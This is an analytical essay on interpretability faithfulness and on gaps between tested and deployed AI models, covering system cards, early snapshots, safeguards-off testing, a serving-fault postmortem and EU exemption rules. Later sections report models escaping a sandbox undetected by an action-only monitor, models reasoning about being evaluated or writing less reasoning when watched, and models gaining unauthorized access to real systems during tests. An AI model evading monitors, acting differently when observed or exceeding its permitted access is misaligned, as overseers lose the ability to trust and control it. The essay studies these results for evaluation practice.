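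Nobody knows the true components of an ordinary language model, but researchers can compare the substitute's Jacobian with the original model's. They treat each Jacobian as a list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists. In the absolute-value example, the memorizing unit scores only 0.58 at *p* for the first three numbers, although its output there is perfect.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) reported this measure for six published transcoders of Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In layer 22 of the smallest model, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's was about 0.3.

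Nearly all of that agreement came from "neuron features", whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron in the original layer. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The later layers of all six transcoders mostly showed the same pattern. Many of the other features represent recognizable concepts, such as particular pairs of words, but they explain little of how the layer responds to small changes.

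A sparse substitute can't match the Jacobian perfectly, because it has only a few active features at a time. To check whether sparsity explained the transcoders' low scores, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the original layer's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features. In later layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the low scores. The comparison may favour the neurons, because they also reproduce the side effects of shared neurons that Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore.

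Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025) that Jacobian agreement in an 18-layer model seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. They propose an alternative in which each active part applies a linear transformation to the input instead of writing in one fixed direction. It matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active parts.

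Addition is another example. Transcoders represented it with many specific lookup features, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to get a number ending in 5. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can add them. The lookup features are accurate, but they miss this structure.

Jacobian agreement is only a partial test of faithfulness, because it covers only very small changes around the tested inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions. The result also depends on which Jacobian researchers compare. In the four true cases of the XOR example, the final answer responds identically to small changes in *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in the original and the simple lookup table. The difference appears only in the second layer's Jacobian, because the original's second layer responds to *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, while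 the lookup table has no such response.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two published cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the concern about skipped steps, but a feature could be faithful without resembling any single neuron.

### What interventions on the original can confirm

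Šekrst and Geld compare replacement models to model organisms in biology, such as laboratory mice, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). Researchers study a convenient substitute and assume it is similar enough to the organism they want to understand. Šekrst and Geld argue that people often question this assumption but seldom test it. If researchers judge a replacement model only by its outputs, they can't rule out that its readable parts correspond to nothing in the original model.

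This is a fair criticism of results that come from the substitute alone. But unlike biologists who study mice to learn about people, interpretability researchers can usually repeat the experiment on the original model.

Šekrst and Geld discuss an example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Based on the replacement model, Claude appeared to identify Texas first and then answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with a California feature in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". If the replacement model had badly misrepresented this step, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld accept that the intervention is therefore a partly independent check on the replacement model, though the features still come from the transcoder.

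The experiment confirms that something in the original model affects which state's capital it names. It does not show that the substitute includes every step or that the model has no other way to reach the answer.

Predictions are also less reliable over longer paths. Anthropic's researchers made the same changes in the original model and in a version of the replacement model corrected to match the original on one prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

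An intervention can seem to confirm the wrong mechanism. Anthropic's method for testing a cross-layer feature changes the feature's output to several layers at once. In the XOR example, using this method to suppress a feature that recognizes a true case would remove both the intermediate values and the final answer. The original model's output would change from true to false, as the lookup table predicts, even though the original doesn't use a lookup table.

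A better test keeps the inputs and the first layer's calculation unchanged but stops the second layer from receiving *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. The lookup table predicts the same answer, but the original model no longer produces it. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test for deciding whether a cross-layer feature has merged repeated copies of one feature or skipped a real step.

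## What do laboratories and regulators require of the tested copy?

Laboratories often test a copy of a model that differs from the one they release. Anthropic reports which training snapshot and which safeguards it tested, but says much less about number format and serving software. The EU's code of practice even lets a developer skip outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025 made its models' answers worse without changing the weights, so the details that developers leave out can affect how a model behaves.

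### Versions in the system cards

A system card is a report that a laboratory publishes with a new model and that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block dangerous tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users.

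Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Unless the card says otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to match what ordinary users get, and the card states which one each test used. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

Testing for dangerous abilities without safeguards makes sense because it gives an upper limit on them. If a model can't help someone build a weapon when nothing stops it, adding a filter won't make it able to. This argument is strongest when the versions with and without safeguards have the same weights, as Mythos and Fable do. A helpful-only version is trained differently, so its weights presumably differ, and the argument then also depends on the assumption that safety training adds no dangerous ability. That assumption is plausible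 because safety training mostly teaches a model to decline.

The card is not entirely clear about what Mythos is. Its summary says that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards", while a later section says it has none. A vetted customer and a tester might therefore be using different systems under the same name. Outside reviewers found the term "AI model" similarly unclear in Google DeepMind's safety case.

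For refusals, a test without safeguards gives a pessimistic result instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, writing code or operating a computer, without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. If the safeguards only add blocks, the released system should block at least as many malicious requests as the tested model refused, but the test doesn't show how many more.

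A model's safety also depends on how people access it. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A business that builds on the API without adding its own safety instructions should expect the weaker result.

The Fable and Mythos card is more than 200 pages long, but its table of contents lists no section on number format or serving software, and its description of the tested versions mentions neither. The Gemma 4 report has the same gap. If the tested and released copies differ only in rounding, refusal rates should barely change, but a 4-bit copy would need its own tests.

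Fast modes make this a practical question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers one that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. A company could gain speed by giving each user more hardware, which might change only the rounding, or by storing the weights in fewer bits. Safety results would carry over much better if the company only added hardware.

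### Early snapshots

Outside testers often need access before a model is finished, so that their results can influence the release. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day Anthropic announced the model. The observations dated from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier. Another METR report calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early". METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

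A test result from an early snapshot could go out of date if training continues. Removing a filter doesn't change a model's abilities, but further training can add to them, so the early result doesn't give an upper limit on what the final model can do.

Tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that a claim about what a model cannot do can become false while the model's name stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, gave an early version ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, describes a newer checkpoint that succeeded in six. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no earlier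 model had done that. Both versions were called Claude Mythos Preview.

Developers may not have time to repeat every outside test on the final snapshot before a release. They could save time by running a few of the tests on both snapshots and repeating the rest only if the scores differ.

### What tests with safeguards off show

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. No security team was watching the simulated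 network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about the system that the institute tested. If the attempts were independent, then at 95% confidence the model's success rate under those conditions was at least

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

The calculation doesn't show what would happen if a member of the public asked the released version to attack a company, because that version might refuse or a filter might block the request. To support a claim that the public version can't carry out such an attack, OpenAI has to rely on these safeguards, so somebody has to test whether they work and whether people can get around them.

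A failure with safeguards off is more useful for judging the released system. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. That model would presumably do no better with safeguards on. Better tools or more attempts might still have changed the result, so the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

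The AI Security Institute also tests how easily other AI systems can monitor a model, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests before release. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from an experiment in which models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. For models tested earlier, the figure was below 15%.

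The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused. If Mythos attempted an escape in all the remaining runs, it escaped undetected in about 0.36 × 0.45, or 16%, of all runs. Neither percentage estimates how often the released model escapes in ordinary use, where people rarely ask it to try and the safeguards are on. The comparison with earlier models is more informative, but refusals complicate it too, because Mythos's success rate would look higher if it mostly refused the hardest escapes.

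In 96% of runs in another test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Testing an exact copy of the deployed system wouldn't solve this problem, because the same network can behave differently when its input includes clues from the prompt and surroundings that it is being tested.

Testers can also be wrong about their own set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They ran without the usual cyber safeguards, which Anthropic says is standard for such tests. A report based on the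 intended set-up would have wrongly stated that the tested models had no internet access.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A deployed system can also start to differ from the tested one after release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, attributes the worse answers some users had received from Claude since August entirely to faults in the infrastructure that runs the model. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three.

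The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Some users were affected more than others because their follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

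On August 25, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers introduced another fault, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. This produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters that Karvonen and colleagues mention, as well as obvious errors in code.

The remaining fault came from a mismatch in number formats. Claude's software computes next-token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, can convert some operations to fp32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes gave different results, and the most likely token disappeared from the choices.

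As a simplified example, suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.4010 in fp32, and the next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the next step reads the same probability in bf16, where neighbouring values in this range are about 0.002 apart, it gets 0.4004 and discards the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed tokens disappearing and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second problem. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

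The error was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The faulty code also gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so an auditor who reran it there would have seen the intended behaviour instead of what users got.

### Why the evaluations missed them

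Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Reports began in early August but looked like normal variation in feedback. By the end of the month there were enough of them for Anthropic to start an investigation, which found all three faults.

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and tries the change on a small group. It says these evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also noisy, which makes a fault that affects few requests hard to detect. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and 0.8% of its requests go to the wrong server. Even if every misrouted answer were wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.7 points on average, which is less than its standard error of about 0.9 points. A test that didn't go through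 the public routing system would show no fall.

The symptoms also varied between platforms, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect the rise in complaints on August 29 with that day's change in how it distributed requests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made examples harder to find.

Anthropic reversed the faulty changes in September, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and moved some operations to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Continuous evaluation is probably the most useful of these changes for safety claims, because it tests the deployed system directly.

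The account describes lower-quality answers, not more harmful ones. But if a refusal depends on the most likely first token and that token is missing, the model has to start its answer differently and may not refuse. A refusal rate that Anthropic measured before August 2025 would therefore have been weak evidence of how often the model refused the affected requests.

Other faults occur outside the part that runs the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a tester who used only the API would have found nothing wrong.

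### The EU's "similarly safe" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for developers who sign it. According to the European Commission, these commitments apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk.

Signatories must have independent evaluators test their models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it can show that the new model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the code is already established. That judgment rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports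 for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests for a small update, but its safety depends heavily on whether the benchmarks measure the risk in question. Kadadekar found quantized copies that kept their quality scores but refused far fewer harmful requests, so comparable scores on general tasks wouldn't be enough.

The tests also need to be large. If an old model and a new one each comply with 5% of 1,000 harmful requests, their true rates could still differ by about 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The new model might comply with nearly 7% of such requests, almost 40% more than the old one. Small differences can also add up if a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, so it is better to compare every version with a model that has had the full set of tests.

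Anthropic uses a related argument in its card for Opus 5.5. It concluded that the model didn't reach its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 also hadn't improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. But Anthropic ran the tests on Opus 5.5 itself and used the older model only to interpret the results, which gives stronger evidence than skipping a test because the two models are similar.

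### Sameness, similarity and disclosure

None of these approaches requires a bit-exact match between the tested and deployed systems. Anthropic's statement that Fable and Mythos have identical weights comes closest, but their arithmetic and safeguards could still differ.

The EU's exemption allows only a limited difference, since the new model has to be about as safe as the old one. Anthropic's rule for its three kinds of hardware also allows only a limited difference. Anthropic calls its equivalence standards "strict", but the postmortem gives no numerical limit, so outsiders can't check whether a given server meets them.

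System cards mainly disclose how the tested version of a model differs from the one people use. A reader of the Fable and Mythos card can learn that a test used Mythos instead of Fable and take that into account, but the card doesn't limit how large the difference can be. Disclosing differences is easier than proving equivalence, and it may be enough for tests of dangerous abilities, because a version without safeguards is supposed to be the worst case.

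More complete disclosure would take little extra work, because the EU's code already requires signatories to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years. If those records included the snapshot, number format, software versions and safeguards used in each test, a regulator investigating an incident could find out whether the developer had tested the system that caused it.
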